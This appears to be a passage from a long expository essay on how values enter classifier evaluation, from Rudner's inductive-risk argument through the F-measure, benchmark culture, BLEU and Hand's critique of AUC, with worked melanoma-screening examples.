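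Rudner thought that scientists make value judgements even when they don't consciously weigh harms. Someone who uses the 5% level out of habit still accepts a particular risk of error, just as an engineer who ranks models by accuracy still sets $k$ at 1. Rudner argued that making such decisions unconsciously left part of the scientific method "scientifically out of control", and that scientists would be more objective if they specified which value judgements they were making.

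The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The argument from inductive risk is hard to fault if one grants its first step, so the most influential reply was an objection to that step.

### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

Jeffrey considers a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to use it on a child, and a vet wants to use it on a pet monkey. If the doctor thinks injecting live virus is as bad as throwing away 100,000 good doses, the doctor should reject the batch when the chance of contamination is above about one in 100,000. If the vet puts the figure at 100 doses, the vet should use the batch unless the chance is above about one in 100. Suppose the chance is one in 1,000. The doctor should then reject the batch and the vet should use it, so a scientist who declares the vaccine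 either safe or unsafe gives one of them the wrong answer. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake.

Scientific laws make the problem worse, because people rely on them for countless purposes. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Instead, they could report a hypothesis's probability and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own values.

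Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that determining that the probability is $p$ means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities, just as they should not accept any others. On his view, a person can believe something to a certain degree without first accepting a statement about that degree of belief.

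That may be right about belief, but a scientist who advises other people has to report something. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any probability between 2% and 5%, and the doctor's threshold is 3.5%. The doctor will decide differently depending on whether the scientist reports 3% or 4%. The scientist can report the whole range, but then has to decide how wide to make it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's original argument and repairs the argument partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones.

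Jeffrey was less sure of his proposal than people often suppose. He listed "great difficulties" with it, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious. He added that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. He also mentioned an alternative, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each use. This suits a classifier built for a single clinic, where the developer can ask what a missed case would mean to the people there.

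### From accepting a hypothesis to reading a slide

Levi (1960), in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?*, kept the idea that scientists accept hypotheses but separated accepting from acting. A researcher can believe that a vaccine is clean and still refuse to inject a child with it, because the aim in believing is to find the truth, while the aim in injecting is to protect the child's welfare. Scientists still have to decide how cautious to be about error. Levi thought that they adopt shared standards of caution when they commit to scientific inference, and need no further judgement about practical harms. This separation suits a physicist better than a skin cancer tool such as DERM. When DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent queue without a separate step of belief first.

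These authors were all arguing about the end of an inquiry, when the evidence is in. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, revived the argument and extended it to earlier stages, including the choice of methods and the description of data. Her examples came from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. In one, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as cancer will miss fewer real tumours but report more false ones, which makes dioxin look more dangerous. The final probability therefore already reflects the pathologist's values when regulators apply their own, and regulators who receive only that probability cannot see how the borderline slides were treated.

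Douglas limited the claim to research in which errors have consequences outside science that people ought to consider. That covers most classifiers used in hospitals, banks and courts.

### Error costs inside a classifier

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that values shape machine learning models while developers are building them. Training usually adjusts a model's internal numbers to make the total loss on past examples as small as possible. The loss function derives from Wald's, and developers can assign different losses to different errors. Karaca's example is a bank sorting credit applicants. If the bank cares more about winning business than about security, rejecting a reliable customer should carry a larger loss than accepting an unreliable one. If it cares more about security, accepting an unreliable customer should carry the larger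 loss. The two settings can produce different models from the same data, and the data don't determine which setting is right.

Karaca presents this as a conflict with Jeffrey, who wanted to keep such costs out of scientific method. The conflict is real for the model in the example, which outputs only "accept" or "reject". If a model instead gave the right probability of default for every applicant, both versions of the bank could use it, each with its own threshold, as the doctor and the vet could share one probability.

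Karaca is more conciliatory about testing. He calls comparing a model's predictions with the right answers "purely epistemic", or concerned only with what is true, but says that deciding whether the result is good enough involves social values. Counting errors does seem to be free of ethics once the labels are fixed. But Karaca also treats the suitability of a metric as purely epistemic, and recommends F1 for data in which one category is rare because it takes the imbalance into account. In the melanoma example, F1 is higher for model C (0.248) than for model B (0.067), because C raises 400 fewer false alarms, though it finds one melanoma fewer. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is as bad as 500 false alarms should still choose B. F1 is therefore not neutral about how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a false alarm, even though it takes the imbalance into account.

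Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies Rudner's point to deciding when a model is accurate enough. An image recognition program that detects people can be wrong a quarter of the time if it switches on office lights, but it should be nearly perfect in a self-driving car. Johnson also argues that even apparently neutral reasons for a design, such as simplicity, can't be cleanly separated from social values. In a sleeping pill trial, for example, treating men's metabolism as the standard was the simpler assumption, and it led to women receiving doses that were too high.

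In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Sterkenburg objected that this second argument is too quick. One of his examples is a neural network from 1989 that read handwritten digits on American mail. Its designers built into it the knowledge that a visual feature useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts. That choice can be explained without mentioning politics, because they had good reason to think this was true of images and it helped the network read new digits correctly.

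Other choices in the same project had no such justification. The designers trained the network to minimise squared error because their training method couldn't work directly with the number of misread digits. Sterkenburg calls such choices non-epistemic, but leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same class as ethical and social values. It seems better to keep them apart, because a developer who picks a loss function for being easy to compute has not weighed anyone's interests, although the choice may still affect those interests. Sterkenburg does not contest the argument from inductive risk, and notes that philosophers generally regard it as the stronger of the two.

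### Whether a probability is enough

Many classifiers already do what Jeffrey recommended and output a score or probability. Johnson considers this defence for COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its makers describe the score as a first step, which people then interpret before deciding what to do. A judge might use it to decide whom to detain or who should get help to stay out of trouble. A false positive deprives a person of liberty in the first case and costs the public some money in the second, so the two decisions need different thresholds, which the program does not set.

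Johnson answers that scores influence judges in practice, often in ways that widen differences in sentencing, so the scores' developers share responsibility for the errors. The form of the output also matters, because a judge can't apply the threshold rule to a label such as "medium risk" without knowing what probability it stands for. The philosopher Justin Biddle, whose account Sterkenburg summarises, lists six stages at which developers make value-laden decisions, including the choice of outputs.

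Even if a model reports a plain probability and its users apply the threshold rule correctly, three earlier choices can affect the result.

The first is the training loss. A model with unlimited data and flexibility could get every probability right, but a real one gets some wrong, and the loss function influences which ones. Suppose the referral threshold is 3.5%. One patient's true probability is 80% and the model gives 60%, while another's is 4% and the model gives 1%. Only the second error changes a decision, because that patient should be referred and is not. Yet squared error penalises the first about 44 times as heavily (0.20² against 0.03²). A developer who knows the cost ratio can train the model to be most accurate near the threshold, but its probabilities will then be less useful to users with other thresholds. This partly restores Karaca's objection to Jeffrey.

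Users cannot correct for a value judgement built into a model's training labels. Suppose a pathologist who dreads missing a cancer labels a lesion as melanoma whenever the chance of it is at least 30%. A model trained on those labels will learn to report a probability near 100% for a lesion whose real chance is 30%. A hospital whose own threshold is 50% would then treat lesions that are probably harmless, and nothing in the model's output would reveal the mistake. As in Douglas's dioxin studies, the data record as fact something that depends partly on the pathologist's judgement of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

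Choosing data raises both factual and ethical questions. If a model learns from a clinic where one person in ten has melanoma, a lesion that it correctly rates at 50% there would have only about a 1.8% chance of being melanoma in the general population, provided that melanomas and harmless lesions look the same in both places. An engineer who knows both base rates can calculate the correction, but no calculation can make up for patients who are missing from the data. The digit-reading network learned from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and its designers noted that it failed on handwriting styles missing from its training examples. A misread postcode delays a letter, but the stakes were higher when NICE found hardly any patients with black skin in the studies of DERM. It had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to rely on the tool for them, which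 is the third step of Rudner's argument.

How much these hidden choices matter depends on the case. Karaca reports a similar debate about climate models, in which the philosopher Eric Winsberg argued that values affect even the probabilities scientists attach to their predictions, and Wendy Parker replied that he had exaggerated their influence. Developers can often check how much a choice matters by retraining a model with a different loss or a second pathologist's labels and counting how many patients change sides of the threshold. If few do, Jeffrey's division of labour works well enough, and the cost ratio is the main remaining value judgement.

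## Search engines, shared tests and leaderboards, 1950s to 2021

While philosophers argued about who should weigh errors, librarians and engineers were testing machines that search for documents, and they faced Finley's problem in an extreme form. Suppose a library holds 100,000 documents, ten of which are relevant to a request. A search system that returns nothing is right about the other 99,990, so its accuracy is 99.99%. If the library bought a million more documents on unrelated subjects, that accuracy would rise further without any improvement in the search results.

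The people who tested search systems used recall, the share of the relevant documents that the system returns, and precision, the share of the returned documents that are relevant. Like Gilbert in 1884, they did not count correct negatives, which in search are the irrelevant documents that the system does not return. Adding more such documents to the library changes neither measure. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) traces shared tests of this kind back to the 1960s. A typical test consists of a collection of documents, some queries and a list of the documents relevant to each query.

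Recall and precision were only part of what people wanted from a search. *Evaluation*, a chapter of Van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979), repeats Cyril Cleverdon's 1966 list of six measurable qualities. Besides recall and precision, the list includes how much relevant material the collection covers, how long an answer takes, how the system presents it and how much effort the user has to make. Researchers concentrated on recall and precision, assuming that better scores on these would mean more satisfied users. They also relied on panels of experts to decide which documents were relevant. Van Rijsbergen called relevance subjective, but thought that people disagreed about it too little to invalidate the experiments.

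When a system returns more documents, it finds more of the relevant ones, but its precision usually falls. The right balance depends on who is searching. Someone looking for a pancake recipe wants a good first page and doesn't care how many other recipes exist. A lawyer looking for precedents may need all of them and be willing to read through dozens of useless cases. If one system has better recall and another has better precision, no one can tell from those figures alone which system is better.

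John Swets, who came to the subject from the study of signal detection, wanted a single number for search effectiveness. In 1967 he argued that it would let a buyer ask, "Shall we pay X dollars for Y units of effectiveness?" William Cooper proposed counting how many irrelevant documents users must look through before they find as many relevant ones as they want. A cook can ask for one document and a lawyer for twenty, so each user supplies part of the value judgement. But the measure ignores recall unless a user asks for a certain proportion of all the relevant documents.

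### The F-measure

Van Rijsbergen introduced his own measure by admitting that no experiment can show one pair of precision and recall figures to be better than another, in the way that a physicist can compare two masses on a balance. He thought that stopping there would be "to admit defeat", so he proposed an ordering and listed its assumptions, knowing that critics could challenge each one. One assumption was that returns diminish, so a user might give up a point of precision for a point of recall but refuse to make the same trade again.

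The result, in the form now used, is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. With $\beta = 1$ it is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. A system that returns all 100,000 documents has a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.01%. The ordinary average of the two is about 50%, while F1 is 0.02%.

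The user supplies $\beta$, and van Rijsbergen described this user as attaching $\beta$ times as much importance to recall as to precision. More exactly, $\beta$ is the ratio of recall to precision at which the user would trade a little of one for an equal amount of the other. (His chapter prints this ratio inverted, but the formula gives recall over precision.) If $\beta$ is 2 and a system has 80% recall and 40% precision, the user values another percentage point of either equally.

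The geometric mean, the square root of precision times recall, also has diminishing returns, as Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) point out in *A Review of the F-Measure*. It can rank systems differently from F1. A system with 20% precision and 80% recall scores 0.40 by the geometric mean and 0.32 by F1, while one with 36% of each scores 0.36 by both. Users who accept van Rijsbergen's assumption about diminishing returns could therefore still rank either system first.

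The measure spread beyond libraries through the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of American government evaluations. Programs in the early 1990s read reports of terrorist attacks and filled in forms about the attackers, targets and victims. The organisers found it hard to rank programs on recall and precision separately, so they added van Rijsbergen's measure at the fourth conference, in 1992. Chinchor, in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, explains that the measure favours a program with 50% recall and 50% precision over one with 20% recall and 80% precision, as the organisers wanted. They reported it with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 1 and 2. Christen and colleagues quote a recollection that the name "F-measure" arose by accident, when someone mistook a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book for this one.

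The organisers also had to decide what counted as one error. If a program filled in a form for an invented attack, they could count one error for the whole form or one for every box it had filled in. At the third conference, the main score counted an error for every box of a missed form, but only one error for an invented form. A program could therefore raise its score by filling in more forms, and the fourth conference changed the official score to count every box in both cases. Chinchor notes that people's views on the right penalty varied with what they wanted the programs for. The choice of penalty affected the balance between misses and false alarms before anyone had chosen a value of $\beta$.

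A year later the organisers changed the official metrics again, this time to error rates, and made recall and precision unofficial, as Chinchor and Sundheim report in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*. The F-measure kept spreading anyway. Christen and colleagues trace its spread to text classification, computer vision and the study of tissue images, where they found many papers that gave no reason for using it or said only that others in their field did. Most papers that use it on data with a rare category also leave $\beta$ at 1, so a setting that van Rijsbergen meant users to choose has mostly become a default.

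### What F1 implies about a missed melanoma

Comparing model B with a more cautious model D shows what F1 implies. In the earlier example of 20 melanomas among 10,000 people, model D flags only 30 people and finds 12 melanomas.

| | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 18 | 12 |
| Melanomas missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 500 | 18 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 40% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
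| F1 | 0.067 | 0.48 |

By F1, model D is about seven times as good. If a missed melanoma is as bad as $k$ false alarms, model B costs $2k + 500$ and model D costs $8k + 18$, so B is better when

$$6k > 482, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad k > 80.3.$$

Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is as bad as 100 needless appointments should choose B, even though it has the lower F1 score. Raising $\beta$ reverses the ranking only above about 6.9, far higher than any value used at MUC-4.

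Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, found another way to see the problem. They were studying programs that decide whether records in two databases refer to the same person, and they rewrote F1 as an ordinary weighted average:

$$F_1 = wR + (1 - w)P, \qquad w = \frac{TP + FN}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The weight on recall, $w$, depends on the model's own results. It is 20/50, or 40%, for model D and 20/538, or 3.7%, for model B. Recall therefore has more than ten times as much weight in model D's F1 score as in model B's. Hand and Christen call this a fundamental flaw, because the importance of recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the model being tested.

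Hand and Christen propose comparing models only at thresholds where they flag the same number of cases, which gives each model the same weights. This makes the comparison fair but F1 unnecessary. If two models each flag 30 people, the one that finds more melanomas also has fewer misses and false alarms, so it is better however the user weighs one error against the other. The user still has to decide how many people the models should flag, and Hand and Christen acknowledge that doctors find it very hard to put the balance between misses and false alarms into numbers.

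A defender of F1 could answer that nobody has to write it as an ordinary average, since as a harmonic mean it gives precision and recall fixed, equal weights. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-Measure*, offer a partial defence of this kind. They convert F1 into a measure they call F-star:

$$F^* = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

F-star is the share of people correctly flagged, out of everyone who has melanoma, was flagged or both. It always ranks models in the same order as F1, but it has a plain meaning and contains no shifting weights. It is also Gilbert's first ratio from 1884, which he used to rank tornado forecasts, so ranking models by F1 gives the same order as ranking them by Gilbert's ratio.

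F-star makes F1 easier to interpret, but no more consistent in how it weighs errors. If a model finds one more melanoma on a fixed test set, its F1 stays the same only if it also raises $2/F_1 - 1$ more false alarms. That is about 3.2 false alarms at model D's score and 29 at model B's, and the figure falls towards one as F1 approaches 1. F1 therefore gives a missed melanoma less weight relative to a false alarm the better the model scores, although the harm to the patient is the same.

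A cost ratio of $2/F_1 - 1$ corresponds to a threshold of $F_1/2$. If an engineer tunes a melanoma model for the highest F1, and that maximum is 0.48, the threshold will be about 24%. If the doctor wants to refer everyone with at least a 3.5% chance of melanoma, following the model will mean sending home many patients the doctor wants to refer.

Christen and colleagues give an example of two very different classifiers with the same F1 score, 0.769. Both were tested on 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive. One misses 105 positive cases and raises 12 false alarms, while the other misses 20 and raises 148. In the F1 score, the second classifier's 85 fewer misses therefore offset its 136 additional false alarms, or 1.6 false alarms per miss. The researchers recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1.

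Critics disagree about how widely the problem applies. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls the measure "based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts. *Selecting a classification performance measure*, a 2024 review, more mildly regards such features as "*properties* rather than *shortcomings*", which may suit one problem and not another. For example, ignoring true negatives makes sense for a library search, where the number of irrelevant documents is arbitrary, but less sense in cancer screening, where clearing healthy people is part of the job. The milder view is more convincing, but it justifies using F1 only if somebody has checked that the measure suits the problem, rather than choosing it out of habit.

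### The shared-test method

F1 spread easily because by the 1990s language researchers had come to expect a common test with a common score. This expectation was fairly new. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study based on interviews with language researchers, describes an earlier period of "patient money" from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The agency asked for no specific results, and researchers presented small demonstrations. One recalled that the performance metric was people exclaiming that no machine had ever done that before.

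Such demonstrations were hard to tell apart from showmanship. In the 1960s the engineer John Pierce accused the field of glamour and deceit, and funding for work on speech and language dried up. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) credits the DARPA manager Charles Wayne with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. Church thinks no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time.

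The method became known as the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) lists its three parts: a public set of training examples with the right answers, competitors who all try to predict those answers, and a referee who scores their programs. The referee's test examples must be new to the programs, because otherwise a program could do well by memorising. Bill Highleyman had outlined many of these ideas in a 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), but DARPA had the money to make them standard.

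The best argument for the method is that it protects people from being fooled. A researcher with an impressive theory but a poor program will get a poor score, and a referee who doesn't know the theory can see that. Church and Hestness contrast this with debates settled by the opinion of the highest-paid person in the room. The scores also gave researchers quick feedback. *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes how they could test each change themselves and keep the ones that helped, instead of waiting for an occasional official evaluation. Because the goal and data were already defined, newcomers could take part without belonging to the small circle of people who all knew each other.

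The ImageNet contest shows how well shared tests could work. Programs had to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as right if the correct label was among five guesses. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a kind of program that most computer vision experts then considered unpromising. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Sceptics could see that the method worked without liking it or trusting its inventors, and within a few years most of the field had adopted it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts benchmarks at the centre of the progress in neural networks that followed.

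Church supported the shift to evaluation early on but later worried about its success. Evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Church and Hestness fear that the research literature is turning into "a giant leaderboard", a public ranking of programs by score, in which authors no longer need to explain why anything works. Funders also pushed for measurement. One interviewee in *To Build Our Future* recalled that under Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, the agency's attitude was "show me the metrics".

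*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism, reports Koch and Peterson's argument that the rankings also narrowed research. If only a record score earns a prestigious publication, researchers are safest improving a method that already works. Neural networks improve reliably with more data and computing power, so Koch and Peterson partly blame this incentive for the rapid decline of several other approaches after about 2014. Another explanation is that neural networks were better at the tasks. The two explanations are hard to separate because the evidence for the second is largely benchmark scores.

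### Counting wrong words

A common score makes programs comparable by treating some different failures as equal. DARPA's speech researchers used word error rate, which compares a program's transcript with a correct one:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{missing} + \text{added words}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}.$$

Suppose a doctor dictates "the biopsy shows no sign of melanoma". One program writes "the biopsy shows sign of melanoma", omitting one of the seven words, for an error rate of 14%. Another writes "a biopsy shows no signs of melanoma", getting two words wrong, for an error rate of 29%. The first transcript scores better, but the patient's next doctor would read the opposite of what the biopsy showed.

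This was often acceptable for DARPA's purposes. If programs drop the word "no" about as often as they drop other words, fewer errors overall will mean fewer dangerous ones, and the better recogniser will usually score better over thousands of sentences. Another advantage of word error rate is that two people with the same transcripts will calculate the same figure. It is less useful when the transcript is only a means to something else. A slide in Mississippi State University's *Evaluation Metrics* gives the example "Mr. Sears bought a new suit at Sears". A program can get every word right without identifying which Sears is the man and which is the shop. The slide recommends using F1 to score the names and dates a program identifies.

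Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations. BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002, counts how many of the single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences in a program's output also appear in human translations. It penalises output that is too short. If a human translator wrote "the committee postponed the vote", then "the committee delayed the vote" matches four of five words and two of four word pairs. "The committee postponed the veto" also matches four words, but it matches three pairs and more of the longer sequences, so it gets a higher BLEU score despite being a mistranslation.

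BLEU's inventors meant it for whole collections of text, preferably with several human translations of each sentence. Averaging over many sentences makes such accidents less important, but it can't remove a consistent bias. If one program tends to choose good synonyms and another copies the translators' usual phrasing but sometimes gets a crucial word wrong, the second may get the higher BLEU score however many sentences are tested. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches the reference translations, but readers of a contract or a medical leaflet need the meaning to be right.

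### What 200 papers measured

In the survey mentioned earlier, Hutchinson and colleagues examined which metrics researchers had settled on after three decades of shared tests. They drew 100 papers on language from the ACL conferences of 2017 to 2021, 75 on computer vision from the CVPR conferences of 2019 to 2021, and 25 on medical images from a 2021 conference. They then counted how many of the 195 papers that evaluated a model used each type of metric. Many papers used several.

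| Type of metric | Papers, out of 195 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy or error rate | 76 |
| F-scores, or overlap between image regions | 74 |
| Precision, including BLEU | 48 |
| Area under a curve, which combines results from many thresholds | 44 |

The survey grouped F-scores with overlap because the Dice coefficient, a common measure of overlap, is the same measure as F1. The Dice coefficient compares the part of an image that a model marked, such as a suspected tumour, with the part that an expert marked.

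Most popular metrics barely distinguish between kinds of error. The usual metrics for predicted quantities penalise a guess that is ten too high as much as one that is ten too low, which would be a poor way to judge a program that sets insulin doses. With more than two categories, labelling a photograph of a person as an animal counts the same as confusing two kinds of chair.

The papers also rarely discussed how certain their scores were. Only 31 of the 195 reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and none of the 73 from CVPR did. Some test data were old. Two papers used a collection of English news from 2003 to test whether programs could recognise names. However, 53 papers tested their models on data from a different source than the training data.

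Reading such scores as verdicts on a product requires six assumptions, which Hutchinson and colleagues express as a chain of approximations. The chain starts with everything one might want to understand about a model in its surroundings (its "ecosystem") and ends with accuracy on a test set. $X$ is the model's input, $Y$ is the right answer and $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, with lowercase letters for single cases. For a skin cancer tool, the chain is:

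| Goal of the evaluation | Assumption that leads to it | What an evaluator could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Understand(model + ecosystem) | None | |
| Utility(model + ecosystem) | Only consequences matter | Whether patients agreed to the use of their photographs |
| Utility($\hat{Y}, X, Y$) | Inputs and right answers capture the setting | Whether doctors examine skin less carefully once they have the tool |
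| Utility($\hat{Y}, Y$) | The input no longer matters after the prediction | Whether missed cancers are concentrated on dark skin |
| Average of utility($\hat{y}, y$) | Effects are numbers that can be averaged across people | That a death and a wasted morning may have no common unit |
| Probability that $\hat{y} = y$ | All errors are equally bad | That a missed melanoma is worse than a false alarm |
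| Probability that $\hat{y}' = y'$ on test data | The test data resemble the clinic | That the clinic has different cameras and patients |

The order of the steps in the chain matters because each one removes information that a later correction would need. A hospital might decide at the end that missed cancers matter more than false alarms, and replace accuracy with a measure that weights the two errors accordingly. It still could not tell whether the missed cancers were mostly on dark skin without going back to the photographs, because the chain dropped the inputs two steps earlier.

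Most of these steps are reasonable for some purposes, and no evaluation can avoid them all. Even the cost ratio used for the melanoma models assumes that effects on different people can be added up. Hutchinson and colleagues ask developers to write down the assumptions they can't avoid, and to report precision and recall at several thresholds rather than a single score such as F1. They also doubt that F1 fits the consequentialism of the first step. If the aim is to do the most good, a score should rise with the good a model does, and an average of precision and recall doesn't measure that good.

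### The values that influential papers state

Researchers show what they value in the claims they make for their work, as well as in the metrics they choose. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Abeba Birhane and five colleagues, is a qualitative analysis of 100 highly cited papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The researchers labelled the values each sentence appealed to. The most common included performance, generalisation (doing well on new data), efficiency and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

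Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), argues from these results that even apparently technical values such as accuracy and efficiency are not politically neutral. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had included accuracy among the basic values of science, and critics of science had rarely challenged it. The melanoma models support part of Birhane's argument, because choosing a model by accuracy favours patients who would suffer from a false alarm over those who would suffer from a miss. The choice of which predictions to count, and how heavily, is political, even though the wish for correct predictions is not political in itself. Researchers can make that choice without mentioning it in their papers.

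The 1% figure on harm needs some caution. Authors who propose a general training method may have no particular use in mind, and so have little to say about whom it might hurt. The sampled papers also date from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019, before NeurIPS began asking authors for statements about wider impact in 2020. The figure therefore describes what influential authors wrote when nobody required them to discuss harm.

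Newer, larger surveys suggest that researchers' choice of metrics has changed little. Accuracy was still the most common metric for yes/no predictions at two of the three 2024 conferences that Flores and colleagues examined. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the study of stated values from machine learning to other parts of computer science and tracks how those values change over time. It leaves for later work whether a paper's values are related to its citations or funding. An answer would help show whether researchers emphasise performance because they care about it most or because it gets their papers noticed.

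## Comparing models without stating costs: the area under the curve, 1990s to 2026

Accuracy and F1 both need a decision threshold, and each implies a particular balance between misses and false alarms. Researchers often don't know which threshold a clinic or a bank will use. Since the 1990s, many in machine learning have avoided choosing one by using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which scores a model across all thresholds.

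ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar, where engineers had to decide how strong an echo should be before an operator treated it as an aircraft. Psychologists later drew the same curves to study how people detect faint signals. They could not observe how strongly a person suspected a signal, so they assumed theoretical distributions for it. A machine learning model outputs a score, so engineers can draw the curve directly from the data. Omar and Ivrissimtzis (2019) discuss this difference in *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers*.

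### One curve for all thresholds

The curve plots recall against the false positive rate. Models B and D from the melanoma example could be one program with two thresholds. At the lower threshold, it finds 90% of melanomas and flags 5.0% of healthy people. At the higher one, it finds 60% and flags 0.18%. Each threshold gives one point on a curve that runs from the bottom left corner, where the program flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. If straight lines join these two points and the two corners, the area underneath is 0.94. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

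AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two melanoma patients score 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one sick and one healthy person. The model ranks five of them correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. (A tie counts as half.)

The area equals this probability because AUC is 1 minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each sick person's score in turn. Each of these rates is the share of healthy people who score higher than that sick person.

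AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change the AUC, although a patient with a predicted 90% chance of cancer would then appear to have a 0.9% chance.

### Why AUC became popular

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009), the best-known attack on AUC, begins with its merits. AUC is a single number with several intuitive meanings, and its users don't have to choose any settings, so two researchers with the same data will get the same result. By 2012 more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were using it, according to *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2013). Banks in Britain and the EU most often judged their credit scoring models by the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1.

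If one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, that model is at least as good at any cost ratio, so nobody needs to state one. But curves often cross. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single model dominated all the others on only one of ten data sets.

When curves cross, AUC ranks the models by an average that includes thresholds nobody would use. In the melanoma example, about 96% of the area lies to the right of model B's point, where the program would flag more than 500 healthy people in every 10,000. If a health service chose its model by AUC, the choice would depend largely on performance in that range, even if the service could never follow up so many false alarms.

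### Hand's objection

A worse problem, Hand argued, is that AUC weighs errors differently for each model. Suppose two models, X and Y, each sort the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are sick, into two risk groups.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk group | 500 people at 18% (90 sick) | 50 people at 80% (40 sick) |
| Lower-risk group | 500 people at 2% (10 sick) | 950 people at 6.3% (60 sick) |
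| AUC | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Both models are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the facts: 18% of the people whom X puts at 18% are indeed sick. X has the higher AUC. But if a hospital refers each model's higher-risk group, X misses 10 cases and raises 410 false alarms, while Y misses 60 and raises 10. With a missed case as bad as $k$ false alarms, X costs $10k + 410$ and Y costs $60k + 10$, so Y is better when $k$ is below 8. X is better from there up to 49. (Above 49, the hospital should refer everybody, whichever model it has.)

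Hand worked out which cost ratios AUC uses. As before, a false positive has weight $c$ and a false negative $1 - c$. Let $\pi$ be the base rate. With the threshold at $t$, the average cost per person is

$$R(c,t) = c\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t) + (1-c)\,\pi\,\text{FNR}(t),$$

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the share of sick people the model misses. For calibrated scores, the best threshold is $t = c$, by the threshold rule. Someone who doesn't know $c$ could average the cost over several values of it. Now suppose they choose those values by picking patients at random and using each patient's score $s$ as $c$.

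Among people with score $s$, a share $s$ are sick. Averaging $s \cdot \text{FPR}(s)$ over everyone therefore gives $\pi$ times the average of $\text{FPR}(s)$ over the sick. That last average is the chance that a random healthy person outranks a random sick one, which is $1 - \text{AUC}$. In the same way, averaging $(1-s) \cdot \text{FNR}(s)$ over everyone gives $(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$. Putting the two together,

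$$\bar{R} = 2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}), \quad \text{so} \quad \text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\bar{R}}{2\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

AUC is therefore an average of error costs, and the cost ratios in the average come from the model's own scores. Half of model X's scores are 2%, which corresponds to treating a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and half are 18%, which corresponds to a ratio of 4.6. For model Y, 95% of the weight is on a ratio of about 15, and the other 5% is on a ratio of 0.25, where a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case. But people's views of how bad it is to miss a cancer don't depend on which model is being tested. Hand likens comparing models by AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then calling whoever has the larger number taller.

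Hand and Anagnostopoulos later made the same argument without mentioning costs. AUC is also equivalent to a model's average accuracy when the thresholds come from its own scores. Using AUC to compare models therefore means assuming that how likely a clinic is to choose a threshold of 90% depends on which model it buys.

### The H-measure and the replies

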